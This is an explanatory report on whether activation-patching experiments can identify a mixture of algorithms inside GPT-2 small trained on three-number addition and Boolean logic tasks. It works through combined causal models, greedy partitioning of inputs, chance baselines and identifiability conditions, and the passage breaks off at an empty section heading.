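# Can interventions identify a mixture of algorithms running inside a neural network?

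## What does it mean for a network to run a mixture of algorithms?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks. A network learns its procedure from examples of inputs and correct outputs instead of having it written by a programmer, so researchers look for the procedure in the numbers the network computes between input and output. They propose an algorithm, change some of those numbers mid-run, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network ran that algorithm. Often the proposed algorithm fits only some of the time. One explanation is that the network runs a mixture of algorithms. It might use different procedures on different inputs, or run several at once and combine their results. If these experiments can single out one mixture, that mixture is identifiable, a term from statistics for a quantity that the available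 data determine uniquely.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) took GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, and trained it further until it could perfectly add three whole numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. The network might add X and Y first and then Z, add Y and Z first and then X, or sum all three in one step. All of these routes give the same answer on all 1,000 possible inputs, so checking the network's answers can't reveal which one it uses.

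### Candidate algorithms as causal models

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers write both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the other variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition. Input variables depend on no other variables in the model, no other variables depend on the output variables, and the rest are intermediate. An intervention fixes one or more variables at chosen values and leaves the rules for all the others unchanged.

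A neural network is a causal model in this sense. Its variables are the numbers it computes layer by layer, and the numbers at one layer make up a hidden state. In the addition task, the prompt "X+Y+Z=" is six tokens (units of text), and GPT-2 small computes 768 numbers for each token at each layer, so each hidden state has 4,608 numbers. A candidate algorithm is also a causal model, but a much smaller one. Pîslar and colleagues consider seven candidates for this task, each with a single intermediate variable P and an output O. The last two columns of the table show the result predicted under each candidate in an experiment explained below.

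| Candidate | Rule for P | Rule for O | Prediction, source (4, 5, 6) | Prediction, source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M^X | X | P + Y + Z | 9 | 9 |
| M^Y | Y | X + P + Z | 9 | 13 |
| M^Z | Z | X + Y + P | 9 | 8 |
| M^XY | X + Y | P + Z | 12 | 16 |
| M^YZ | Y + Z | X + P | 12 | 15 |
| M^XZ | X + Z | P + Y | 12 | 11 |
| M^XYZ | X + Y + Z | P | 15 | 18 |

The single-variable candidates describe a stage at which the network has not added anything yet, and the pairwise candidates describe a later stage at which it has added two of the numbers. M^XYZ fits every layer of any network that adds correctly, because each layer must hold the answer or everything still needed to work it out. If a researcher copies all of that information from one run into another, the remaining layers produce the first run's answer, as M^XYZ predicts. Pîslar and colleagues found M^XYZ perfectly accurate at every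 layer, and they call it the trivial model because it fits while leaving the network a black box.

### An interchange intervention in numbers

The standard experiment is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base input, and replaces one internal value with the value it has on another input, the source input.

With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 9, 5) as the source, the candidate M^XY computes P as 1 + 2 = 3 on the base and 4 + 9 = 13 on the source. Replacing 3 with 13 while keeping Z = 3 from the base changes the output to 13 + 3 = 16, which matches neither the base's sum of 6 nor the source's sum of 18. Under M^YZ, the same intervention changes P to 9 + 5 = 14 and the output to 1 + 14 = 15.

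Next, the researcher runs the network on the source and records the part of the hidden state that might hold X + Y. The researcher then runs the network on the base, overwrites the same part with the recorded numbers, and lets the remaining layers compute the output. An output of 16 is evidence that this part of the state plays the role of X + Y.

Only some pairs of inputs can distinguish the candidates. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) uses the same addition task as its motivating example, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. M^XY, M^YZ and M^XZ all predict 12 for this pair, because each of the three numbers rises by 3. In general, a candidate's prediction is the base total plus the change, from base to source, in the sum of the inputs P covers. Two candidates make different predictions only on pairs where those changes differ.

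Researchers can look for X + Y in the hidden state with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity off the network's internal numbers. But a network can carry information that it never uses. When Geiger and colleagues examined BERT, an earlier language model, on a logical inference task, probes found the relevant relation in nearly every location tested. Interchange interventions identified only a few locations where that information affected the answer.

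### Finding the variable inside the network

To run an interchange intervention, we must choose which part of the network stands for P. This mapping is called the alignment. Formally, it assigns each variable of the algorithm a set of network variables and a function that translates their values into values of the algorithm's variable. The sets do not overlap.

The obvious alignment, some neurons for one variable and other neurons for another, can fail even when the network does follow the algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network of two hidden units that computes "p and q". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the hidden units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

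$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero, which is correct on all four inputs. Suppose we align p with $h_1$ and replace $h_1$ for the base input (0, 1) with its value for the source input (1, 1). The algorithm now has p and q both true, so it outputs "true", but the network computes $0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$ and outputs "false". Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees gives one coordinate equal to p and another equal to q. Swapping the p coordinate instead makes the network output "true", so it does run the algorithm, with each variable spread across both neurons.

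Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduced, finds such a coordinate system automatically. It rotates the hidden states of base and source, swaps a chosen number k of the rotated coordinates, rotates back, and lets the network finish. In symbols, with $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the two hidden states and R for a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular and of length one, the patched state is

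$$h' = h_b + R R^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

Gradient descent, the step-by-step error reduction also used to train networks, then adjusts R so that the patched outputs match the candidate's predictions as often as possible. The network's weights and the candidate stay fixed. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues tried k = 64, 128 and 256 and got similar results with all three.

### What an accuracy of 70 percent could mean

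The usual score for a candidate is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions on which network and candidate give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[\,N_{R\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\,\right]$$

Here D is the set of pairs of base and source inputs. $N_{R\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base b when the aligned part of its state takes the value it has on source s, and $A_{P\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the candidate's output after the matching change to P. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

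The scores for the addition task are easy to interpret at the two ends of the network. Up to layer 4, the single-variable candidates fit well, so the network has not begun to add. At layer 11, only the trivial model fits. In the layers between, every candidate except the trivial one is only partly accurate. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. The scores alone do not establish this, because a 70 percent success rate might mean a mostly successful analysis or a completely misleading one, a question they raise themselves.

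M^XY could have an IIA of 0.70 in two different ways. It may be exactly right for a large block of inputs and wrong for the rest. If an interchange succeeds exactly when base and source both lie in the block, a block with share p of the inputs gives an IIA of p², so 0.70 corresponds to about 837 of the 1,000 inputs. Or there may be no such block, and every base input may fail with three in ten sources. In the first case, a researcher should keep the algorithm and find out what distinguishes the other 163 inputs. In the second, the algorithm describes the network poorly on all inputs, and there may be a better candidate.

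An IIA score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, could tell if a price lay between two bounds. Candidate algorithms that check the price against the bounds reached an IIA of 0.86 to 0.90. Two other candidates peaked at 0.70 and 0.72, and Wu and colleagues judged them inaccurate because the answers were only "yes" or "no" and a random rotation scored about 0.5 to 0.6. Chance agreement is much rarer in the addition task, which has 28 possible answers. A patch with no effect would still match M^X when base and source share the same X, but this happens in only one pair in ten.

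A middling score can hide a clean division among the inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports an alignment with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78 on a logic task. When the researchers sorted the inputs by which pairs could be interchanged, they found two groups, with high accuracy within each group and low accuracy between them.

Early work dealt with partial fit by looking for the largest set of inputs on which a hypothesis held without exception. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) ran about 7 million interchanges on BERT, one for every pair of examples in a dataset about negation. They found sets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples that matched their algorithm perfectly. They also noted that BERT might store the variable in different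 places for different inputs. The 2021 paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned the search into a graph problem, where each example is a point and a line joins two examples when the interchange works in both directions. The goal is to find the largest set of points that are all joined to one another. This search is rigid because one failed interchange is enough to keep an example out. It also doesn't show what the network does with the remaining inputs.

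### The combined model

Pîslar and colleagues give those leftover inputs an algorithm of their own. Let $M^1, \dots, M^k$ be candidates with the same input and output variables but separate intermediate variables $V_1, \dots, V_k$. Divide the inputs into cells $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_k$ that do not overlap and together cover every input. The combined model keeps all the intermediate variables and switches them on and off. For a variable V that belongs to candidate $M^j$, the rule is

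$$F^{*}_{V}(\mathbf{v}) = \begin{cases} F^{j}_{V}(\mathbf{v}_j) & \text{if the input lies in } \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbf{v}_j$ stands for the values of the variables that appear in $M^j$, and the empty-set sign is a null value that marks the variable as unused. The output follows the rule of whichever candidate owns the cell.

In their example, the size of X selects the algorithm. The model adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and sums everything at once when X is above 6:

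$$O = \begin{cases} P_{XY} + Z & \text{if } X \le 3 \\ X + P_{YZ} & \text{if } 3 < X \le 6 \\ P_{XYZ} & \text{if } X > 6 \end{cases}$$

$P_{XY}$ equals X + Y for inputs with X at most 3 and is null for all others, and the remaining two variables work the same way in their own cells. On unpatched inputs the combined model always gives the correct sum, as its parts do. This example only illustrates the definition; nobody found this rule in GPT-2.

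Assigning more inputs to the trivial model can make a combined model more accurate but less informative. If every input goes to the trivial model, the fit is perfect but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report strength, the share of inputs assigned to a candidate other than the trivial one. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 inputs have X at most 6, so the strength is 0.6. Choosing the cells from intervention data is a separate problem.

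Under this definition, a combined model makes numerical predictions for interchanges inside a cell but needs a further convention for interchanges between cells. With (2, 4, 7) as the base and (3, 8, 1) as the source, both inputs have X at most 3, so $P_{XY}$ becomes 11 and the output becomes 11 + 7 = 18. If the source is (5, 8, 1) instead, $P_{XY}$ is null on the source, so there is no number to swap in. Pîslar and colleagues score each candidate only on pairs from its own cell.

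### Switching or adding, and where the patch goes

A combined model of this kind is a switching mixture, in which exactly one algorithm determines the output on each input. In an additive mixture, several algorithms contribute to the output on the same input. A language model scores each possible answer, and the algorithms' contributions to those scores can be summed. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses a weighted sum of three mechanisms to describe how language models look up an item from a list.

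An additive mixture can look like a single algorithm. In the earlier example, with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 9, 5), if one patch carries over both X + Y and Y + Z, the route through X + Y raises the score of 16 and the route through Y + Z raises the score of 15. If X + Y has slightly more weight, the network answers 16 every time. A researcher who records only the answer would miss the second algorithm, which is visible in the full list of scores.

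The experiment above is a shared-site test, in which the researcher patches one location and checks which candidate mechanism's prediction matches the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use this method with inputs arranged so that each mechanism predicts a different word. Since the model gives only one answer, at most one prediction can match it.

Pîslar and colleagues use separate-site tests instead, testing each candidate alone by patching at the location DAS learned for it. Several candidates can then pass on the same input. For example, if a hidden state still holds X, Y and Z in three separate parts, swapping the parts for X and Y together yields 16, as M^XY predicts, and swapping the parts for Y and Z together yields 15, as M^YZ predicts. Both candidates pass although the network has not yet added anything. Placing an input in the cell of M^XY therefore shows that M^XY does well on that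 input, but not how well M^YZ would have done.

### Identifiability

A full description of a mixture, m, specifies which candidates are in use, which inputs belong to each, and where in the network each variable is located. D(m) denotes the results of all the interventions a researcher can perform on a network running m. The mixture m is identifiable within a given class if no other mixture m′ in that class has D(m′) = D(m).

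Identifiability depends on both the class and the interventions. If the researcher can only feed in numbers and read off sums, D(m) is the same for all seven candidates, and none of them is identifiable. If the researcher can also patch one known location that holds P, and the same candidate applies to every input, a single interchange with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 9, 5) identifies that candidate, because the seven predictions in the last column of the table are all different. If different candidates can apply to different inputs, there are 7¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign them, and that interchange provides evidence about only two of the inputs. If the location of P is also unknown, each assignment has many possible alignments.

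The seven algorithms on the list are only a selection. Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps. Wu and colleagues likewise caution that an IIA of 100 percent shows that a candidate is a correct description of causal structure in the network, "though perhaps not the only correct abstraction".

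## How can each input be assigned to an algorithm?

Seven candidate algorithms and 1,000 inputs allow too many assignments to try them all, so Pîslar and colleagues build one step by step. They measure how well each candidate explains every pair of inputs, find the largest available group that one candidate explains well, assign the group to that candidate, and repeat the search on the remaining inputs. The search is greedy, meaning it never revises an earlier choice.

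### Recording the interventions in a graph

Each candidate first needs its own alignment. For the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues ran DAS for six candidates at each of the 12 layers with three subspace sizes. This gave 216 alignments, each trained on 256,000 pairs of inputs. A combined model reuses these alignments without further training.

They then pick one layer and build a graph for each candidate, with one node per input. Any two inputs allow two interchanges, since either can be the base. The edge between them has weight 1 if the network matches the candidate in both directions, 0.5 if it matches in one, and 0 if it matches in neither. With 1,000 inputs, the graph for one candidate has 499,500 pairs and summarises 999,000 interventions. The candidate's accuracy on a set S of inputs is the average weight within it:

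$$\mathrm{IIA}(S) = \frac{2}{|S|\,(|S|-1)} \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} w(i,j)$$

### Growing a cell by hand

The researcher sets a threshold λ, the lowest acceptable accuracy within a cell. For each candidate, the search sorts the inputs by degree, taken here as the total weight of an input's edges. It then goes down the list, adding each input that keeps the average weight at λ or above. The largest set found across the candidates becomes the cell for its candidate.

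Suppose there are six inputs, A to F, two candidates, and a threshold of 0.8. The weights in this table are invented, and every pair not listed has weight 0 under both candidates.

| Pair | Weight under M^XY | Weight under M^YZ |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 0 |
| A–C | 1 | 0 |
| B–C | 0.5 | 0 |
| A–D | 0.5 | 0 |
| C–D | 0 | 1 |
| C–E | 0 | 1 |
| D–E | 0 | 1 |
| E–F | 0 | 0.5 |

Under M^XY, A has degree 2.5, B and C have 1.5, D has 0.5, and E and F have 0. The search starts with A and B, whose edge has weight 1. Adding C makes the average edge weight (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83, which is high enough. Adding D would lower it to 3/6 = 0.5, so the search skips D, and it skips E and F for the same reason. Under M^YZ, the order is E, C, D, F, A, B. The first three have an average edge weight of 1, and adding F would lower it to 3.5/6 = 0.58. The two sets are therefore {A, B, C} and {C, D, E}.

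The sets are the same size, and in the published pseudocode a later candidate replaces an earlier one only if its set is strictly larger. If M^XY comes first in the list, it receives A, B and C. The search then repeats on D, E and F. M^YZ receives D and E, and the trivial model receives F.

If M^YZ comes first, it receives C, D and E, and M^XY receives A and B. This second partition explains as many inputs and is more accurate, with an average of 1 in both cells. Which algorithm the network supposedly uses on C therefore depends only on the order of the list.

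Other details of the search can also change the partition. In Pîslar and colleagues' prose description, the search stops at the first input that breaks the threshold, but in their pseudocode it skips that input and tries the next. Their worked example begins with the candidate that has the highest overall accuracy, although the general rule is to choose the largest set.

Checking every possible set would avoid these problems, but finding the largest fully connected set in a graph is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large graphs. Li and colleagues use a more thorough shortcut. They start a search from each of the ten best-connected inputs, and at each step they add the input that keeps the share of successful pairs highest. They require at least 98 percent of the pairs in a set to succeed in both directions.

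### Strength against faithfulness

Pîslar and colleagues judge a partition by its strength, the share of inputs outside the trivial model's cell, and by its faithfulness, the IIA within the cells. Lowering the threshold lets more inputs into the cells, so strength rises as faithfulness falls. In the six-input example, with M^XY first in the list, the strengths are:

| Threshold | M^XY alone | M^YZ alone | Combined |
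|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| 0.8 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| 0.5 | 4/6 | 4/6 | 6/6 |

The last row looks best but is the least informative about individual inputs. At a threshold of 0.5, D joins the cell of M^XY even though D fails completely with B and C and works in only one direction with A. The threshold applies to the cell's average, so well-explained inputs can offset badly explained ones.

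This matters even at high thresholds. Suppose a candidate algorithm succeeds on every pair drawn from 900 of 1,000 inputs and fails on every pair that includes one of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is about 0.9² = 0.81, so at a threshold of 0.8 it can be assigned all 1,000 inputs, including the 100 it never explains.

The table also shows that the combination does at least as well as either candidate alone. The procedure guarantees this, because its first cell is the largest that any single candidate can produce and later cells only add inputs. A gain from combining candidates is therefore expected, so the evidence is the size of that gain compared with what unrelated candidates would produce.

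### Three-number addition at layer 7

Pîslar and colleagues had reason to look at the middle of the network because, between layers 4 and 11, M^XY and M^Z are more accurate than the other nontrivial candidates, though still imperfect. They suggest that X + Y has an advantage over the other two pairs because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right. When it processes Y, it can already use X but not Z.

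They partitioned the 1,000 inputs at layer 7, with thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. Combining M^X or M^Y with M^XY explained more inputs than any of those candidates alone. Combining M^Z with M^YZ or M^XZ also helped. Combining all the candidates worked best at thresholds of 0.9 and above, but at 0.8 the combinations lost their advantage.

These cells need not represent different ways of adding. If some inputs fit M^X at layer 7 and others fit M^XY, the network may take the same steps on all of them but be further along on some. Pîslar and colleagues describe their candidates as "different points of a computational process", which fits this reading. A partition at one layer cannot distinguish a difference in method from a difference in timing. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to follow the same inputs through several layers and check whether the network later computes X + Y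 on the slower ones too.

### Boolean expressions at layer 10

The second task is to work out whether a logical expression is true. Each expression has the form OP₁(OP₂(X) B OP₃(Y)). X and Y are each true or false, B is "and" or "or", and each OP is either "not" or an operator that changes nothing. These six two-way choices give 64 inputs. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small until it answered all 64 correctly.

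The network could solve the task from the inside out, computing X′ = OP₂(X) and Y′ = OP₃(Y), joining them with B, and applying OP₁ last. Alternatively, it could use De Morgan's laws, by which "not (P and Q)" equals "(not P) or (not Q)", and "not (P or Q)" equals "(not P) and (not Q)". It would then apply OP₁ to X′ and Y′ before joining them, giving V = OP₁(X′) and W = OP₁(Y′), and swap "and" with "or" if OP₁ is "not". Pîslar and colleagues wrote a separate candidate for each input variable and each intermediate value, 12 in all besides the trivial model.

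They chose layer 10 because the candidates' scores began to separate there. At perfect faithfulness, no single candidate explained more than half of the 64 inputs. Combining M^X′ with either M^X or M^OP₂ raised the share to 75 percent, or 48 inputs. M^OP₂ and M^V together explained 88 percent, about 56 inputs. At a faithfulness threshold of 0.8, every candidate could explain all 64 inputs by itself.

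Pîslar and colleagues describe both as toy tasks. In each, a researcher can list every possible input, test every pair, and write down plausible algorithms in advance. A language model working on ordinary text has far too many possible inputs to list, so any partition would have to come from a sample.

### Interventions between cells

The accuracy of a partition counts only pairs of inputs in the same cell. If the 48 Boolean inputs split into cells of 32 and 16, the cells contain 496 + 120 = 616 of the 2,016 possible pairs. A faithfulness of 100 percent would then apply to only about 31 percent of the pairs.

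The other pairs can provide the most useful evidence. For example, the two candidates make different predictions when the base is "True and True" and the source is "not (True and True)". X′ is true in both, so M^X′ predicts that the answer stays true after the patch. V is true in the base but false in the source, so M^V computes "False and True" after the patch and predicts false.

When base and source have the same outer operator, however, M^X′ and M^V make identical predictions because of De Morgan's laws. If a partition puts the expressions with an outer "not" in one cell and the rest in another, no pair within either cell can show whether the network uses X′ or V. Only pairs with one expression from each cell could show this, and the partition excludes them.

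Interventions between cells also test whether a boundary is real. In the six-input example, the partition that assigns C to M^XY separates it from D and E, even though interventions between C and either of them succeed perfectly under M^YZ. Checking those two edges would show that M^YZ extends beyond its cell. Li and colleagues compare success within and between groups, and the low success between groups on their logic task supports the division there.

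A combined model makes no prediction for pairs of inputs assigned to different algorithms, but a researcher could test each candidate algorithm on these pairs as if it applied to both inputs. If both candidates fail, that would support the boundary between them. If either succeeds, that would suggest that the set of inputs assigned to it is too small.

### Inputs that fit several candidates

Each candidate algorithm has its own location in the network, so one input can pass the tests for several candidates. The partition still assigns the input to only one of them and removes it from the other graphs.

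In layer 4 of the addition network, M^X, M^Y and M^Z all fit well because the network still holds the three numbers separately. The greedy search would assign most inputs to whichever candidate had the largest set and leave few for the other two. Someone who saw only the partition might conclude that the layer represents X on most inputs and Y or Z on a few, when it represents all three on all inputs.

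M^XY and M^Z, the two best candidates in the middle layers, raise the same difficulty. Geiger and colleagues (2021) wrote an algorithm for this sum in which X + Y and Z are separate variables. A network that followed it would hold X + Y in one place and Z in another, and both candidates would pass on every input. If noise made each of them fail on a few pairs, the greedy search could still divide the inputs between them and make one algorithm look like two.

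A researcher can detect this with numbers already in the graphs, by reporting the average success of every input in a cell under each candidate, using the same set of partner inputs. If inputs in the cell of M^XY score 0.98 under M^XY and 0.30 under M^Z, the scores support assigning them to M^XY over M^Z. If they score 0.98 and 0.97, the assignment mostly reflects the order of the search.

### How large a cell could chance produce?

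The method uses the same edges to select the cells and to score them. A search through enough sets of inputs will find some with perfect accuracy even if interchanges succeed at random, so the size of a cell needs to be compared with the size expected by chance.

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* compares the fully connected sets in its graph with those expected by chance. The graph has 2,678 examples, and the network chooses between two answers. If each edge were present with probability 0.5, the expected number of fully connected sets of any given size above 20 would be below 10⁻⁸. The largest set in the real graph had 98 examples.

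Pîslar and colleagues give no such comparison for their partitions. The estimate that follows is an original calculation, not a published result. Let n be the number of inputs and p the probability that an edge has weight 1, and assume that the edges are independent. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k inputs, and all k(k − 1)/2 pairs among them must succeed. The expected number of fully connected sets of size k is

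$$E_k = \binom{n}{k}\, p^{\,k(k-1)/2}$$

For 1,000 inputs, p = 0.7 and k = 26, the expected number is about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ × 4.5 × 10⁻⁵¹, or 8. Raising k to 27 brings it far below 1.

| Inputs | Edge probability | Set size | Expected number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 25 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 26 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 27 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 14 | 200 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 15 | 12 |
| 64 | 0.75 | 16 | 0.5 |

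The largest fully connected set would therefore have about 26 of 1,000 inputs in the first case and about 15 of 64 in the second. A greedy search would often find a smaller set. A second candidate with its own random edges could add another cell of nearly the same size. Combining two meaningless candidates would then almost double the strength, so an improvement over single candidates is weak evidence. On the Boolean task, two such cells would cover fewer than 30 inputs, far below the 48 and 56 that Pîslar and colleagues report.

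But real edges are not independent, and this makes large sets much easier to obtain. Suppose a patch has no effect, so the network always gives the base input's answer. M^X predicts this answer whenever base and source have the same X. The 32 Boolean inputs in which X is true therefore form a perfect cell. Among the other 32, X′ is true for 16, and these form a perfect cell for M^X′. Together, the two cells cover 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75 percent. Pîslar and colleagues report the same 75 percent for combinations with M^X′, and no single candidate exceeded the 50 percent that a patch with no effect can reach.

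The patches did have some effect. A patch with no effect would match M^X on about 75 percent of all pairs, because changing X leaves the answer unchanged about half the time. The real alignments scored at least 80 percent, since every candidate could explain all 64 inputs at that threshold. The 88 percent for M^OP₂ and M^V is also higher than a patch with no effect could reach, since it could explain at most 48 inputs with that pair. Even so, the 75 percent figure alone is not evidence that the network switches between two candidates.

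The addition task has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Ten pairs of numbers satisfy X + Y = 11, and each can be combined with ten values of Z. These 100 inputs form a perfect cell for M^XY under an idle patch, whereas independent edges would allow a cell of only 26 inputs.

Something similar may explain a result from Li and colleagues, who tested whether one part of the language model Llama-3.1-8B represents the language people speak in a city. The alignment worked on only 14.3 percent of interchanges overall, but on about 98 percent within each of two groups the search found, one of mostly English-speaking cities and one of mostly Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the language unchanged, so a patch that had no effect would also pass that test. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment separates a few large language groups but does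 not capture language in general.

Geiger and colleagues used a partial safeguard in 2021. They called a pair impactful if the candidate predicts that the patch will change the answer, and they accepted a fully connected set only if it had at least one impactful edge. This excludes an idle patch, which fails on every impactful pair. But a set of 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so a single impactful edge is a weak requirement. Pîslar and colleagues' search omits this check. A stricter score would count only impactful pairs and report how many each cell contains.

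Selection also begins before the search for cells. For the Boolean task, Pîslar and colleagues trained each alignment on 4,096 pairs, the number of possible ordered pairs of 64 inputs, so the alignments had already adapted to many of the pairs that later became edges.

A researcher can address this with held-out inputs by training the alignments on one group of inputs, finding the cells in a second, and measuring accuracy in a third. Because a cell is just a list of inputs, the researcher also needs a rule that places new inputs in cells, such as "X is at most 3" or a trained classifier like the ones Li and colleagues use. If the original cells arose by chance from independent edges, accuracy on new inputs would fall to the overall edge probability, from 100 percent to about 70 percent in the first example above. But an idle patch would keep its perfect score, because new inputs with the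 same X would also pass. The held-out score therefore has to use impactful pairs.

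## When do different mixtures give the same intervention results?

More than one partition can accurately predict the results of the same new, impactful interventions. A researcher can often tell whether this will happen before running the network, because it depends on where the candidgate partitions' predictions differ.

### The separation condition

The condition below was derived for this report and is not a published result. It applies to a shared-site test with a fixed alignment and no noise, so the researcher knows which location to patch, and the output always matches the prediction of the candidate that the network uses on the base input. Let $c(b)$ be the candidate that mixture m assigns to base b, and let $A^{i}(b,s)$ be the output that candidate i predicts for base b and source s. An interchange on a network running m outputs $A^{c(b)}(b,s)$.

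A researcher can tell candidates i and j apart on base b only if some permitted source s satisfies

$$A^{i}(b,s) \neq A^{j}(b,s)$$

If no permitted source separates the two candidates on input b, every experiment on b gives the same result under both, and more data will not distinguish them. If a permitted source does separate them, a single interchange with that source rules out at least one of the two. Two mixtures m and m′ therefore give identical results, D(m) = D(m′), exactly when no permitted source separates their candidates on any input where the mixtures differ.

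Each input on which interventions can't distinguish two candidate algorithms can be assigned to either one, which doubles the number of mixtures that fit equally well. With 20 such inputs, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, of these mixtures.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition for causal models in general. It gives each intervention a penalty that grows with its distance from the observed situation, and sets a limit on that penalty. Models that agree on every permitted intervention within the limit form a class. Raising the limit can split a class into smaller ones, but for any given limit, a learner can at best find the right class.

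The procedure repeatedly picks an intervention for which the remaining candidates predict different results, runs it, and discards the candidates that predicted wrongly. It stops when the remaining candidates predict the same result for every permitted intervention. Each of them then correctly predicts how the true system responds to all permitted interventions, including those the procedure never ran.

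This guarantee holds only if the true system was among the initial candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested image classifiers for which it was not, including networks that bypassed a unit on which every candidate relied. The procedure could then certify a wrong answer without warning. Twenty extra random interventions refuted 69 percent of the certificates that covered the bypassed unit. A researcher who considers seven candidate algorithms for addition faces the same risk if the network uses a different one.

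### A source that separates all seven candidates

For the base (2, 3, 4), which sums to 9, each candidate predicts 9 plus the change in the numbers that its P covers.

| Source | Change in X, Y, Z | M^X | M^Y | M^Z | M^XY | M^YZ | M^XZ | M^XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 7) | +3, 0, +3 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| (5, 6, 7) | +3, +3, +3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
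| (3, 5, 8) | +1, +2, +4 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 16 |

With the source (5, 3, 7), an output of 12 is consistent with four candidates: M^X, M^Z, M^XY and M^YZ. Adding the source (5, 6, 7) separates these four into two pairs but doesn't distinguish the candidates within either pair. The source (3, 5, 8) distinguishes all seven candidates on its own, because every selection from 1, 2 and 4 has a different total.

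A source like this exists for every base. All seven predictions differ when none of the three changes is zero, no two have the same size, and none equals the sum of the other two. Changes of 1, 2 and 4 meet these conditions, whether each is an increase or a decrease. They are always possible because any number from 1 to 5 can increase by up to 4, and any number from 6 to 10 can decrease by up to 4, without leaving the range. For the base (9, 3, 10), for example, the source (8, 5, 6) changes the numbers by −1, +2 and −4, and the seven predictions are 17, 18, 19, 20, 21, 23 and 24.

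Under these assumptions, all 7¹⁰⁰⁰ mixtures are identifiable. The number of possible mixtures doesn't in itself prevent identification, because a researcher can determine separately for each base input which algorithm the network uses.

### When base and source use different algorithms

This result assumes that the base input's candidate determines the outcome. That assumption is reasonable if the patched location carries several quantities from the source and the rest of the network uses one of them. But the location might hold only one number, computed by whichever candidate the network uses on the source. The rest of the network would then use that number as the base's own P.

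The two possibilities predict different outputs. Suppose the network uses M^XY on the base (2, 3, 4) and M^YZ on the source (3, 5, 8). If the location carries several quantities, the network reads the source's X + Y = 8 and outputs 8 + 4 = 12. If the location holds only the source's Y + Z = 13, the network outputs 13 + 4 = 17. Pîslar and colleagues avoid the question by scoring only pairs within a cell.

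If the location holds one number, some mixtures become indistinguishable even when every source is available. On the input (1, 2, 3), X + Y and Z are both 3, so M^XY and M^Z both store a 3. M^XY later adds Z and M^Z later adds X + Y, so both add 3 to whatever number a patch puts in that location. Using (1, 2, 3) as the source doesn't distinguish them either, because both supply a 3.

This problem affects a limited set of inputs. Let g(x) be the number that the network stores on input x. The output of an interchange is the base's sum minus g(b) plus g(s), so we can calculate the difference between any two stored numbers from the results. If the inputs include (1, 1, 1) and (10, 10, 10), we can also work out the stored numbers. The network can store only 1, 2 or 3 on the first and only 10, 20 or 30 on the second, and each of the nine combinations has a different difference.

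Ambiguity remains only on inputs where two candidates store the same number. This happens on the 280 inputs with at least two equal numbers, and on another 120 where one number is the sum of the other two. On these 400 inputs, a researcher might choose the tied candidate that the network uses on similar inputs. That choice would rest on a preference for simple rules, since no interchange could support it.

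### Candidates that pass at separate sites

With a well-chosen source, one output can't confirm two candidates. But testing candidates at separate sites produces a separate output for each, so several can be confirmed. If a layer still holds X, Y and Z in separate parts, all seven predictions for the source (3, 5, 8) can be correct, each at a different site.

If three candidates pass on each of 1,000 inputs, there are 3¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign one of them to each input, all with perfect accuracy. Reporting every candidate that passes on each input, instead of choosing one, removes this ambiguity.

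### Restricted sources

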